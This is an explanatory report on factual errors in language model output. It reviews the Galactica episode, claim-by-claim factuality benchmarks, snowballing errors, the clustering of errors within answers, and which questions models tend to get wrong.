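# Mixed reliability in language model output and whether it is structural or temporary

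## What is the complaint about mixed reliability?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, summarise papers and draft articles. Much of the output is correct, but some is false, and the false parts are as fluent as the true ones. Critics argue that this is worse than ordinary unreliability because readers cannot tell which parts to trust.

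The best-known complaint about mixed reliability concerned Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta released in November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Galactica* as a remedy for information overload in science. They trained it on a selected body of text, most of it from 48 million papers, and hoped such a model could write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on demand. It did well on benchmarks. Its largest version scored 20.4% on a hard mathematics test, while PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size, scored 8.8%.

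Meta also put a demo online where anyone could enter a prompt. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality*, by JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reports that users soon got it to write papers on the health benefits of eating crushed glass and an encyclopedia article on Soviet bears in space, with invented citations. Meta took the demo down on November 17, after three days, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model* (2023). Researchers could still download the model.

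The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Few Words About Bullshit*, asked whether AI had come to "mixing reality with bullshit so finely we can no longer recognize the difference". The post opens with a remark by Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about good food and dog excrement blended until nobody can tell which is which. Hofstadter made the remark in a 2007 interview. He was describing the books of Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, two writers known for bold forecasts about intelligent machines, a context Marcus did not mention. Hofstadter found the sense and the rubbish in those books hard to separate because Kurzweil and Moravec were smart people. The same reasoning applies to language models, since the bad parts of a source are harder to spot when the source is generally competent.

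*Experiment with GALACTICA* (Davis, 2022) records better illustrations of Marcus's charge than bears in space, which would fool nobody. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked the demo for an article on the experiment to determine the gravitational constant, then checked each claim, meaning each checkable statement within the longer answer. The article described the wrong experiment, NASA's Gravity Probe B, a satellite test of general relativity. Much of what it stated about that satellite was true: which two effects it tested, that the physicist Leonard Schiff proposed it, and that Francis Everitt worked on it. But the sentence that correctly credited Schiff with the proposal also wrongly called him a student. The article placed him in graduate school at Princeton in 1960 and dated his doctorate to 1962, but he received it from MIT in 1937. It dated Everitt's doctorate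 eight years too late and didn't name the university; he received it from Imperial College in 1959. It also said that an earlier mission, Gravity Probe A, was cancelled in 1966 because of budget cuts, but that mission flew in 1976. Davis could not determine whether a Stanford physicist named William Fairbank had ever helped to propose gravity experiments.

A second article, on transits of Venus across the Sun, opened with a correct definition. It then dated the first recorded transit to 362 BC, nearly two thousand years before the telescopes needed to see one, and ended with a list of dates running backwards almost year by year through the sixteenth century. Any reader can see that something is wrong with that list, but the false date for Schiff's doctorate looks like a true one, and only someone who looks it up will find the mistake.

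Researchers call a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination. Meta's Galactica team had expected some hallucinations. A year after the launch, Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, gave an account of it that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced. The team had eight people, about a tenth as many as other groups, and Taylor said it was overstretched and "lost situational awareness" when it released a "demo of a base model without checks". It had relied on four disclaimers about hallucination and on users' good faith. The team had also hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, which would have helped with later training, but Taylor conceded that they should have known better.

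### How a language model writes

Taylor's defence depends on what a base model is. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (Galactica's had about 50,000). The program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next.

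After the text "Schiff received his doctorate in", a language model should produce a year. If the training text clearly established the year, the model will assign nearly all the probability to 1937. Otherwise, it will spread the probability over years plausible for a physicist of roughly that period and pick one. Either way, the reader gets a normal sentence with a year in it. JPxG and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins by asking why Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada. A model like Galactica goes on to supply reasons, because reasons usually follow such an opening, without consulting a source on whether the invasion took place.

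The probabilities come from pretraining. Engineers run the network over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers (its weights) to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They do this by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. False sentences in the text count in this average exactly as true ones do. The network becomes accurate about the world as a by-product, to the extent that the text is true and repeats facts often enough for the network to learn them. Many facts are rarely repeated. For a given kind of fact, such as the years in which physicists earned their doctorates, the share that appears exactly once in the training data is called the singleton rate, and it matters a good deal in the theory of these errors.

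Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on rewards for getting things right. Galactica had no separate post-training stage. Instead, Taylor and colleagues mixed some task prompts into the pretraining text, about 0.3% of the total. They left comparison with the usual method to later work, along with verification, which they called critical for any production use.

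This only partly excuses the model. The team had relied on clean data to make Galactica more truthful, and it helped only slightly. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model's answers are truthful, the largest Galactica chose the right option 26% of the time, against 21% and 19% for two bigger models trained on general text. The team fairly concluded that bad data alone does not explain the problem. Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, later told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific text, but a five-point lead at such low scores is weak support for that claim. Galactica also lacked post-training. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two weeks after Galactica came down, had been through post-training and still produced confident, plausible falsehoods, which OpenAI admitted would be "challenging" to fix. Taylor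 is probably right that checks and further training would have spared Meta some embarrassment, but they would not have ended the complaint.

### Three claims in one complaint

Marcus's sentence packs together three separate claims about language models, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One complaint is that language models make errors. Nobody disputed this in 2022, not even Galactica's makers, Taylor and colleagues, who had written that models storing information in their weights "may blend information together". The complaint is weak on its own, because encyclopedias and textbooks also contain errors and people still find them useful.

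Another is that the errors are finely mixed with correct statements, meaning that they are scattered closely among them rather than concentrated in a few bad answers. Davis's article on Gravity Probe B mixes right and wrong claims even within single sentences. Another example from that week was less finely mixed. Marcus reported that an article Galactica wrote about him was 85% wrong (The Decoder, *Danger to science*, 2022). An answer that is wrong nearly throughout is easier to catch, because a user who checked two or three statements in it would probably discard the whole thing.

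The last claim is that nothing marks the errors out. In this report, separability means how well some signal distinguishes wrong claims from right ones. The signal might be the wording, the topic, the confidence a model states, or the activity inside the network. Separability depends on who is judging and what they can use. Davis separated the true from the false by looking things up, but the critics meant that a reader with only the text could not do so. After trying the demo on familiar subjects, Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, predicted text that would be "realistic but wrong or biased" and hard to detect.

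Expertise helps people catch errors, but experts are the ones who least need the answer. Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, asked Galactica to explain concepts from their own fields. It used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, and it confused related algorithms with one another. They pointed out that if only a specialist can check an explanation, the tool is useless for explaining. In a starker case from the blog AI Weirdness, a smaller version of Galactica was asked for the highest power that a room-temperature microwave laser has reached. It answered about 11 watts, which sounds reasonable to anyone outside the field but is too high by a factor of roughly a billion.

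Disclaimers do little about this. Meta AI's *Galactica 120B* (2022), the information sheet published with the model, cautions against using it in production without safeguards because language models may hallucinate. The warning is true, but it applies equally to the sentence about what Gravity Probe B tested and the sentence about Schiff's doctorate. A reader who heeds it trusts both a little less and still does not know which to check.

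The same gap weakens the defence of Galactica by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder reported that LeCun compared it to a driving assistant, a convenience for someone who stays in charge. A driver can see when the car is leaving its lane. The comparison holds only if a scientist can also see when the text is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

None of these trials gives an error rate, the share of claims or answers that are wrong, because people chose their own prompts and posted the outputs that struck them. The Galactica episode is good evidence that unmarked errors occurred finely mixed with correct statements, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how often this happened.

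### Why the arrangement of errors matters

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the two later claims. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers with 40 claims each, and 2% of the claims are wrong. That makes 800 errors in 40,000 claims.

If errors occur independently and each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, the probability that all 40 claims in an answer are right is 0.98 to the power 40, or about 45%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 446 would have no errors and 554 would have at least one. Most of the faulty answers, about 364, would have exactly one wrong claim and 39 right ones.

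If the same 800 errors were concentrated in as few answers as possible, 20 answers would be entirely wrong and the other 980 would contain no errors.

If the errors stay scattered but each has a reliable flag, there are still only about 446 answers without errors. But answers contain fewer than one flag on average, and a reader can look up or ignore the flagged claim.

| The 800 wrong claims are | Clean answers out of 1,000 | What a careful reader must check |
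|---|---|---|
| Scattered, with no flags | about 446 | All 40 claims in each answer |
| Gathered in 20 answers | 980 | One claim in each answer |
| Scattered, each with a flag | about 446 | The flagged claims only |

The error rate per claim is 2% in every row, but the error rate per answer is 55% in two rows and 2% in the other. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is per claim or per answer.

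The difference is clearest in spot checks, which people normally use to decide whether to trust a source. In the gathered case, a reader who checks ten claims in an answer and finds them all right has cleared the entire answer. In the scattered case, the same reader has learned nothing about the remaining 30 claims, and there is still about a 45% chance that at least one of them is wrong. People ordinarily assume that a source careful about one thing is careful about the next, but that assumption fails when errors are finely mixed with correct claims.

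Real errors will not match any row exactly. Claims within an answer depend on one another, real flags miss some errors and mark some true claims, and a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong middle name. The example leaves out these complications to isolate the effect of how errors are arranged.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the statements it gives 80% confidence are right. Calibration can solve the problem of inseparability, but it doesn't always. A model that gave 98% confidence to each of the 40,000 claims would be perfectly calibrated, but wouldn't help the reader find the 800 errors. Another model might give 100% confidence to 36,000 claims, all of them right, and 80% confidence to the other 4,000, of which 800 are wrong. It would be equally calibrated and have the same error rate, but its reader would have four doubtful claims to check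 in a typical answer instead of 40.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. If the second model left out everything it was unsure of, it would avoid all 800 errors but also lose 3,200 correct claims. A pharmacist might accept that trade, while someone collecting ideas for an essay might not. Abstention works only as well as the signal used to choose which claims to drop, and the first model has no such signal, so it cannot make the trade at all.

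### What "structural" can mean

Many critics in 2022 argued that mixed reliability could not be fixed. The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean* called language models "fundamentally unsuited for tasks where accuracy is important" and predicted that Galactica would keep producing misinformation barring some enormous breakthrough. People who agree tend to call the problem structural, meaning that it follows from what such systems are, but they have different systems in mind.

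In its strongest sense, "structural" means that the fault is in every language model. The linguist Emily Bender took this position on Galactica, arguing that language models have access only to the distribution of word forms in their training data, not to truth. The argument that models are indifferent to truth also applies to every language model, as do some of the mathematical proofs that a text predictor must state falsehoods. If such a claim is correct, engineering within the approach cannot remove the fault. The claim also carries a high burden of proof, because a single language model without the fault would refute it.

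In a weaker sense, the fault belongs only to a class of models. Taylor and colleagues wrote about blended information in models that hold all their knowledge in their weights. They contrasted these with models that use retrieval, which look up documents to base their answers on, and they thought even larger models would probably need retrieval for fine-grained facts such as the sequence of a particular protein. Taylor's later defence, that the public had been shown a raw base model, is also a claim about a class. Such a fault can be permanent for the class and still be avoidable, because developers can build a different kind of model.

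The weakest sense of "structural" covers models built under present incentives. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so developers who want a high score have a reason to train it to guess. If the test also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.8 points. Errors with this kind of cause may last a long time, but people could change them by changing what they reward, even with the same network.

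Each sense can apply to one part of the complaint and not to another. Some errors may be unavoidable in every language model, while the lack of any sign marking them may come from how developers train models, which they can change. A proof that errors can never reach zero also doesn't establish how many there will be. In the example above, one wrong claim in fifty means 800 errors in 1,000 answers, while one in fifty thousand means about one error.

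## How are errors spread within a single answer?

Grading a whole answer as right or wrong doesn't show where its errors are, so researchers split the answer into claims and check each one. This method became standard after *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) applied it to short biographies written by language models.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Annotators then split every biography into claims, starting from a draft split made by a language model. For example, "Leonard Schiff, a student, proposed the experiment" becomes the false claim that Schiff was a student and the true claim that he proposed the experiment. ChatGPT's output averaged 4.4 claims per sentence and about 35 per biography. A second group of annotators looked up each claim in English Wikipedia and marked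 it supported, unsupported or irrelevant. An answer's score is the share of its claims marked supported. A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding prompts it declined.

InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 42.5%. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering, scored 71.5%.

About 32% of ChatGPT's claims were unsupported and another 10% were irrelevant, mostly because they elaborated on an earlier claim that had turned out wrong. Reading its score as a 42% error rate therefore overstates its errors. The "unsupported" category also includes some claims that are not false. When the team re-examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, three were annotators' mistakes and five were matters of opinion. The score also gives every claim equal weight, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method.

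A model can also raise its score by writing less. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore separates precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, from recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer covers. Wei and colleagues had already combined the two in 2024 for LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to *IUQ* (2026). Their automatic checker, SAFE, uses a language model to split the answer into claims and look up each one through Google instead of a fixed source, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with recall measured against K, the number of supported claims a reader would want. If K is 64, an answer with 32 supported claims and 8 unsupported ones has 80% precision and 50% recall, which gives an F1@K of 62%. An answer with three claims, all supported, has 100% precision but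 an F1@K of 9%.

The choice between precision and the combined score still affects which models look best. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested gpt-5.5, grok-4.3, claude-sonnet-4-6 and others on writing from supplied source material in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The two measures gave different rankings in all three languages.

### How reliable the automatic checkers are

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It finds relevant Wikipedia passages and has a language model use them to judge whether a claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best version of the checker came within two percentage points of the human score, but no version was best for all three. One version was off by only 0.4 points for ChatGPT but by 9.9 points for Perplexity.

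Matching the total is also a weak test of a checker. One that judged every claim at random would have given ChatGPT 50%, only 8.3 points off, but would have been useless for finding the wrong claims. Min and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. As a checker, ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller model did, but its totals were less accurate because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The smaller model made more mistakes, but they tended to cancel out. Studying how errors are arranged requires the individual verdicts, where the checkers are weakest.

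*FactAlign* (2024) gives another sign of this. It replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and compared the results with the original. The two checkers' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims but at 0.82 for unsupported ones.

These weaknesses in checking matter more as models improve. If 8 of 1,000 claims are false and a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, it will flag about 10 true claims, more than the total number of false ones. In the 2023 study, even two human annotators judging the same claims agreed only 88% to 96% of the time. A measured error rate near 1% is good evidence that a model seldom errs, but a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between models is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

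### What newer models score

OpenAI ran both tests on the models it released in 2025. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, got 3.7% of claims wrong on the FActScore biographies, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The older reasoning model o3 got 24.2% wrong, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got 5.6%. Web access cut the rate to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

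Small open models are still far behind. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested eleven of them without web access and used Claude with web search to check their claims. Claude found support for 65% of the claims that the largest model, Qwen3-32B, made in FActScore biographies, but for only 37% of its claims on subjects that real users had raised with chatbots.

Most people's prompts don't ask for biographies or encyclopedic facts. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers prompts from actual ChatGPT use and counts errors both by claim and by answer. The last column below, calculated from OpenAI's figures, gives the share of answers that would contain an error of any size if errors occurred independently across claims.

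| Model | Wrong claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with a major error | Answers with any error, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 4.8% | about 29% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 11.6% | about 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 20.6% | about 66% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 22.0% | about 70% |

The measured rates are far below the calculated ones, partly because OpenAI counts an answer only if it contains a major error. The rest of the gap would mean that errors are concentrated in fewer answers, but the chart doesn't show how many answers have minor errors, so the size of each part is unknown.

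In a later test, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of answers, according to the news site Aigazine, which reported on OpenAI's system card. GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. Its claim error rate was a quarter of the rate in the earlier chart, but its rate per answer was higher, so the prompts and grading greatly affect the results. Isolated errors would produce roughly these figures if answers had about seven claims each. If answers had many more claims, the errors must have been clustered in the same answers or mostly minor.

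OpenAI has since moved to counting errors by answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. The test records whether an answer has any error, so it does not measure how many correct claims surround the error.

### Which claims go wrong

Models get specific details wrong more often than general statements. LongFact has one set of prompts about concepts and another about particular things, such as people and places. Without web access, o3 got 5.9% of claims wrong on concepts and 7.9% on particular things. Its error rate was 24.2% on the FActScore biographies, many of which are about obscure people. For gpt-5-thinking, the three rates were 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7%.

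Among the 30 Perplexity errors that Min and colleagues examined, ten contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia over a number, a date or a name. Perplexity gave November 25th, 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, while Wikipedia gave November 2020. It also listed a baseball player as Pitcher of the Year when he had been Pitcher of the Week. In each case most of the sentence was right and one detail was wrong.

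Errors are even more common in references. GPT-5 without web access got 39% of citations wrong, according to the researcher Akari Asai in a *Nature* article excerpted by Human Progress. The article reports that the same model got 1.4% of claims wrong on LongFact. The tests differ, so the two rates can't be compared exactly, but the gap is too large for the difference in tests to explain all of it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) also found invented citation details throughout language models' answers to scholarly questions. A citation combines several arbitrary details (authors, year, title, journal), and a mistake in any of them makes the citation wrong.

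### Whether errors come early or late

In all three systems that Min and colleagues tested, claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than claims near the start. They suggested that this is partly because biographies open with facts that training text repeats often, such as nationality and profession, and move on to rarer ones. They also suggested that early mistakes may lead to later ones.

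Summaries make a cleaner test because the model is given the source and does not have to rely on memory. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) split model-written summaries into five equal parts and scored how well the source supported the claims in each. For Llama 3.1 8B, summarising Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Scores for news summaries written by people dipped in the middle and then recovered, so a decline towards the end is not inherent to summaries.

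Not all models show this pattern either. Mistral 7B often scored lowest at the start. By the final sentence, Llama's attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier text, focused much more on the summary's own text, while Mistral's did not. This fits the idea that a model drifts away from its source, but a correlation across a handful of models is weak evidence. The score for the last part also depended on the procedure, rising from 0.64 to 0.75 when Llama summarised the source in pieces and then merged the results.

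*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) tested models that describe images. The researchers cropped the images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Each change made errors appear earlier. This would make sense if models begin to invent details when they run out of visible ones to describe, and length alone can't explain it.

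Chakrabarti found late errors in small language models as well, and argued that bigger models decline faster. On a version of LongFact, Qwen3-0.6B began with 63% of its claims unsupported, and that rate rose by 14% in relative terms over the answer. Qwen3-32B began at 11%, and its rate rose by 153%. But a small starting rate makes any relative rise look large. In percentage points, the five Qwen3 models from 1.7B upwards all worsened by roughly 15 to 23 points, with no clear trend by size. Overall, 75% of the 32B model's claims were supported, compared with 37% of the smallest model's. The evidence that answers get worse as they go on is good, but it doesn't support the paper's opening statement that "bigger language models are less reliable".

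### Snowballing

Early errors might cause later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where a model generates a false statement, then supports it with further falsehoods that it would otherwise reject. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities.

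These questions take several steps of reasoning, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", so the network had to produce the answer in a single calculation, before writing out any reasoning. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%. Each wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685.

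Zhang and colleagues then took the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the false claims to the opening word staying in the text and the model continuing consistently with it.

One weakness of the design is that the correct reply to every follow-up question was some form of "no", so a model inclined to say no would seem to know more than it did. The effect of answering first is clearer. When prompted to think step by step, the models made no mistakes on the senator questions and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. Even then, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately.

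Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested the snowballing explanation on ordinary factual questions about obscure subjects. They collected 111 answers in which one of three newer models had stated a wrong fact and built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with another wrong fact lowered the share just as much, so the drop cannot be credited to the correction. When asked the question on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases, so in the rest they could not have recognised the mistake they were building on.

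The drop calls for some caution because Sadi and colleagues chose answers in which further claims already rested on a wrong fact, so almost any rewriting would tend to reduce the errors. They acknowledge that some of the later errors may have been made up independently of the first and avoided by chance when the wording changed. The two studies are compatible because Zhang and colleagues asked questions whose parts the models could check, while Sadi and colleagues asked about facts the models mostly lacked.

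Chakrabarti measured how often one error follows another, without editing any text. In Qwen3-8B, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time when the previous claim was supported and about 50% of the time when it was unsupported, a ratio of 1.71. For the smallest model, the ratio was only 1.08. A hard topic could produce the same pattern, since all of its claims are more likely to be unsupported. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the ratio stayed above 1. Difficulty could still contribute to the pattern, because one part of a topic may be harder than another.

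To test causation, Chakrabarti ran a larger model alongside the smaller one. Where the two disagreed sharply, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of the tokens they disagreed about most, while holding their average disagreement fixed. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. Later errors therefore depend partly on the choices a model makes after the first error. But the larger model may have improved the answers by knowing more, and Chakrabarti describes the result as an upper limit on the possible gain, not a usable fix.

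Mistakes can spread further in longer tasks. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traced errors through systems that search, read and write reports over many steps. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the work. An open-source system had fewer of these errors early on and more at the end.

### Whether long answers must fail

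Yann LeCun argued in lectures in 2023 that models that generate answers one token at a time are doomed because their errors accumulate. He assumed that each token has a probability *e* of making the answer incorrect and that later tokens cannot correct it. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1−*e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

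The arithmetic is right, but the formula only works if every token carries the same risk, and most carry almost none. In "Schiff received his doctorate in 1937", a competent model has little uncertainty about any word except the year. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in Qwen3 models. As the models grew, they agreed more closely with a stronger model on average, and the remaining disagreement became concentrated in rare, extreme cases. It makes more sense for *n* to be the number of risky choices, which is closer to the number of claims.

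Errors within an answer are not independent. They cluster, which makes an entirely correct answer more likely, but the chance is still small. If we take Chakrabarti's two rates for Qwen3-8B and assume that each claim depends only on the one before, about 37% of claims will be wrong in the long run. An answer of ten claims then has about a 3% chance of being entirely right, compared with 1% if errors were independent.

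The assumption that a model can't recover from an error holds up better once the error is in its answer. None of the 111 faulty answers in Sadi and colleagues' study included a correction, even though one of the three models reasons before it answers. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 only occasionally acknowledged and revised a mistake. A model that reasons first can still discard a wrong step before the reader sees it, which is probably why thinking step by step helped so much with the questions about senators and primes.

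Studies of long tasks support both the structural and the temporary view. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) found that in three models' solutions to school mathematics problems, the loss of information about the correct answer grew faster than linearly with length. Harder problems also need longer solutions, so length may not be the cause. Sinha, Arun and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), avoided this confusion by giving models all the facts and the plan for a long task, so that the models only had to carry out the plan. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in the text. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason before each answer largely did.

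The formula also sets no lower limit on *e*. An answer has an even chance of being entirely right when it contains about 0.69 divided by *e* claims, which is 69 claims at an error rate of 1% and about 690 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows answers ten times as long with the same chance of being entirely right. LeCun was right that a long answer is likely to contain a mistake somewhere, but how long depends on *e*, and an answer that counts as a failure because of one wrong date may still be useful.

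### How fine the mixing is

Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims. If errors were scattered at random, with 4.4 claims in every sentence and 58.3% of claims supported, about 89% of sentences would be mixed. Some of the difference arises because support varied with how well known the person was, from about 80% of claims for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. But random scattering within those two groups would still make 62% of sentences mixed for the best-known people and 54% for the most obscure. These figures would be somewhat lower if they accounted for variation in sentence length, since a sentence with only one claim can't be mixed. ChatGPT's errors were therefore clustered, though many still appeared in the same sentence as a supported claim.

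Chakrabarti's rates for Qwen3-8B imply that in about 37% of pairs of neighbouring claims, one is supported and the other is not, compared with 46% if unsupported claims were scattered randomly. Unsupported claims came in runs of about two, and supported ones in runs of between three and four. Checking one claim therefore gives a little information about the next, but very little about the rest of the answer.

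Correct and false claims are mixed differently at the error rates of the best current models, but the pattern can only be estimated roughly because OpenAI's published rates do not show the order in which errors occur. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about two thirds of 40-claim biographies contain no errors, and four in five of the rest contain exactly one. If errors instead cluster as they do in the small models, more biographies would have no errors and the faulty ones would have more.

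## Can anyone predict which questions a model will get wrong?

Scattered errors would do less harm if readers knew beforehand which questions a model was likely to get wrong. Someone who knew that a model was unreliable on obscure people could use it for famous ones and look up the rest. Min and colleagues checked biographies written by ChatGPT and found that it did far worse on obscure people than on famous ones, which suggests such a rule. Other researchers have tested rarity and several other warning signs, mostly with short questions. They score each answer as right or wrong, so their error rates are per answer, not per claim.

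### Rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on the number of training documents that could have supplied the answer. They ran name-recognition software over public training sets. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, got 25% of trivia questions right when about ten documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

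The count is crude. When the team read a sample of 300 matching documents, only a third contained enough to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder for other reasons, but people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on exactly those questions. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the matching documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy collapsed on questions that had once had many such documents. That is good evidence that repetition in the training text causes the accuracy, at least in models of that period. (The singleton rate captures the extreme case, facts that appear only once.)

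A reader can't see these counts and has to go by how famous the subject is. Kandpal and colleagues tested a similar measure by counting documents that mention Dante alone, or Florence alone. Those counts also correlated with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappeared for questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents. A subject's fame is therefore little help in predicting whether a model will get an obscure fact about it right. Switching to another developer's model may not help either, because the facts that were rare in one training set were mostly rare in the other four they examined.

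In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted about 18,000 questions by the popularity of their subjects. They told models to reply "unsure" when not confident, so that wrong answers could be counted separately from missing ones.

| Model and subject | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, popular | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4, middling | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, rare | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |
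| Llama 2 70B, popular | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, middling | 13.2% | 33.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, rare | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Both models got fewer questions right as subjects became rarer. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers, because it declined more often, while Llama 2 gave more wrong ones. Rare subjects accounted for 23% of the answers GPT-4 attempted and 27% of its errors, so a reader who checked only those answers would have missed nearly three quarters of the mistakes. For Llama 2, the figures were 33% and 38%. Ordinary users don't ask equal numbers of questions about each group or invite the model to say "unsure", so these shares would differ in practice.

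Some wrong answers came from confusing the subject of the question with something more famous. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, instead of Stuart Woods. *RPDR* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of language models to mix up rare facts with popular ones. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, still treat the loss and distortion of rare facts as an open problem and say the usual evaluations obscure it.

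### Questions that people find hard

Difficulty is a fairly good guide to which questions a person will get wrong. Anyone who can add 50-digit numbers, for example, can add two-digit ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same holds for language models. They tested 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address.

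Each task had its own measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. The team converted these to a common scale, the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe", for instance, scores 18. They gave the models every item in 15 phrasings and sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no real answer).

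Accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, so human difficulty does predict errors on average. But the team found no level of difficulty at which users could rely on the answers. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The closest any model came to being reliable was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

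Models mostly did not decline to answer more often as questions got harder. If they had, a user could at least have trusted the answers they did give. Later models largely gave plausible wrong answers where earlier ones had declined to answer.

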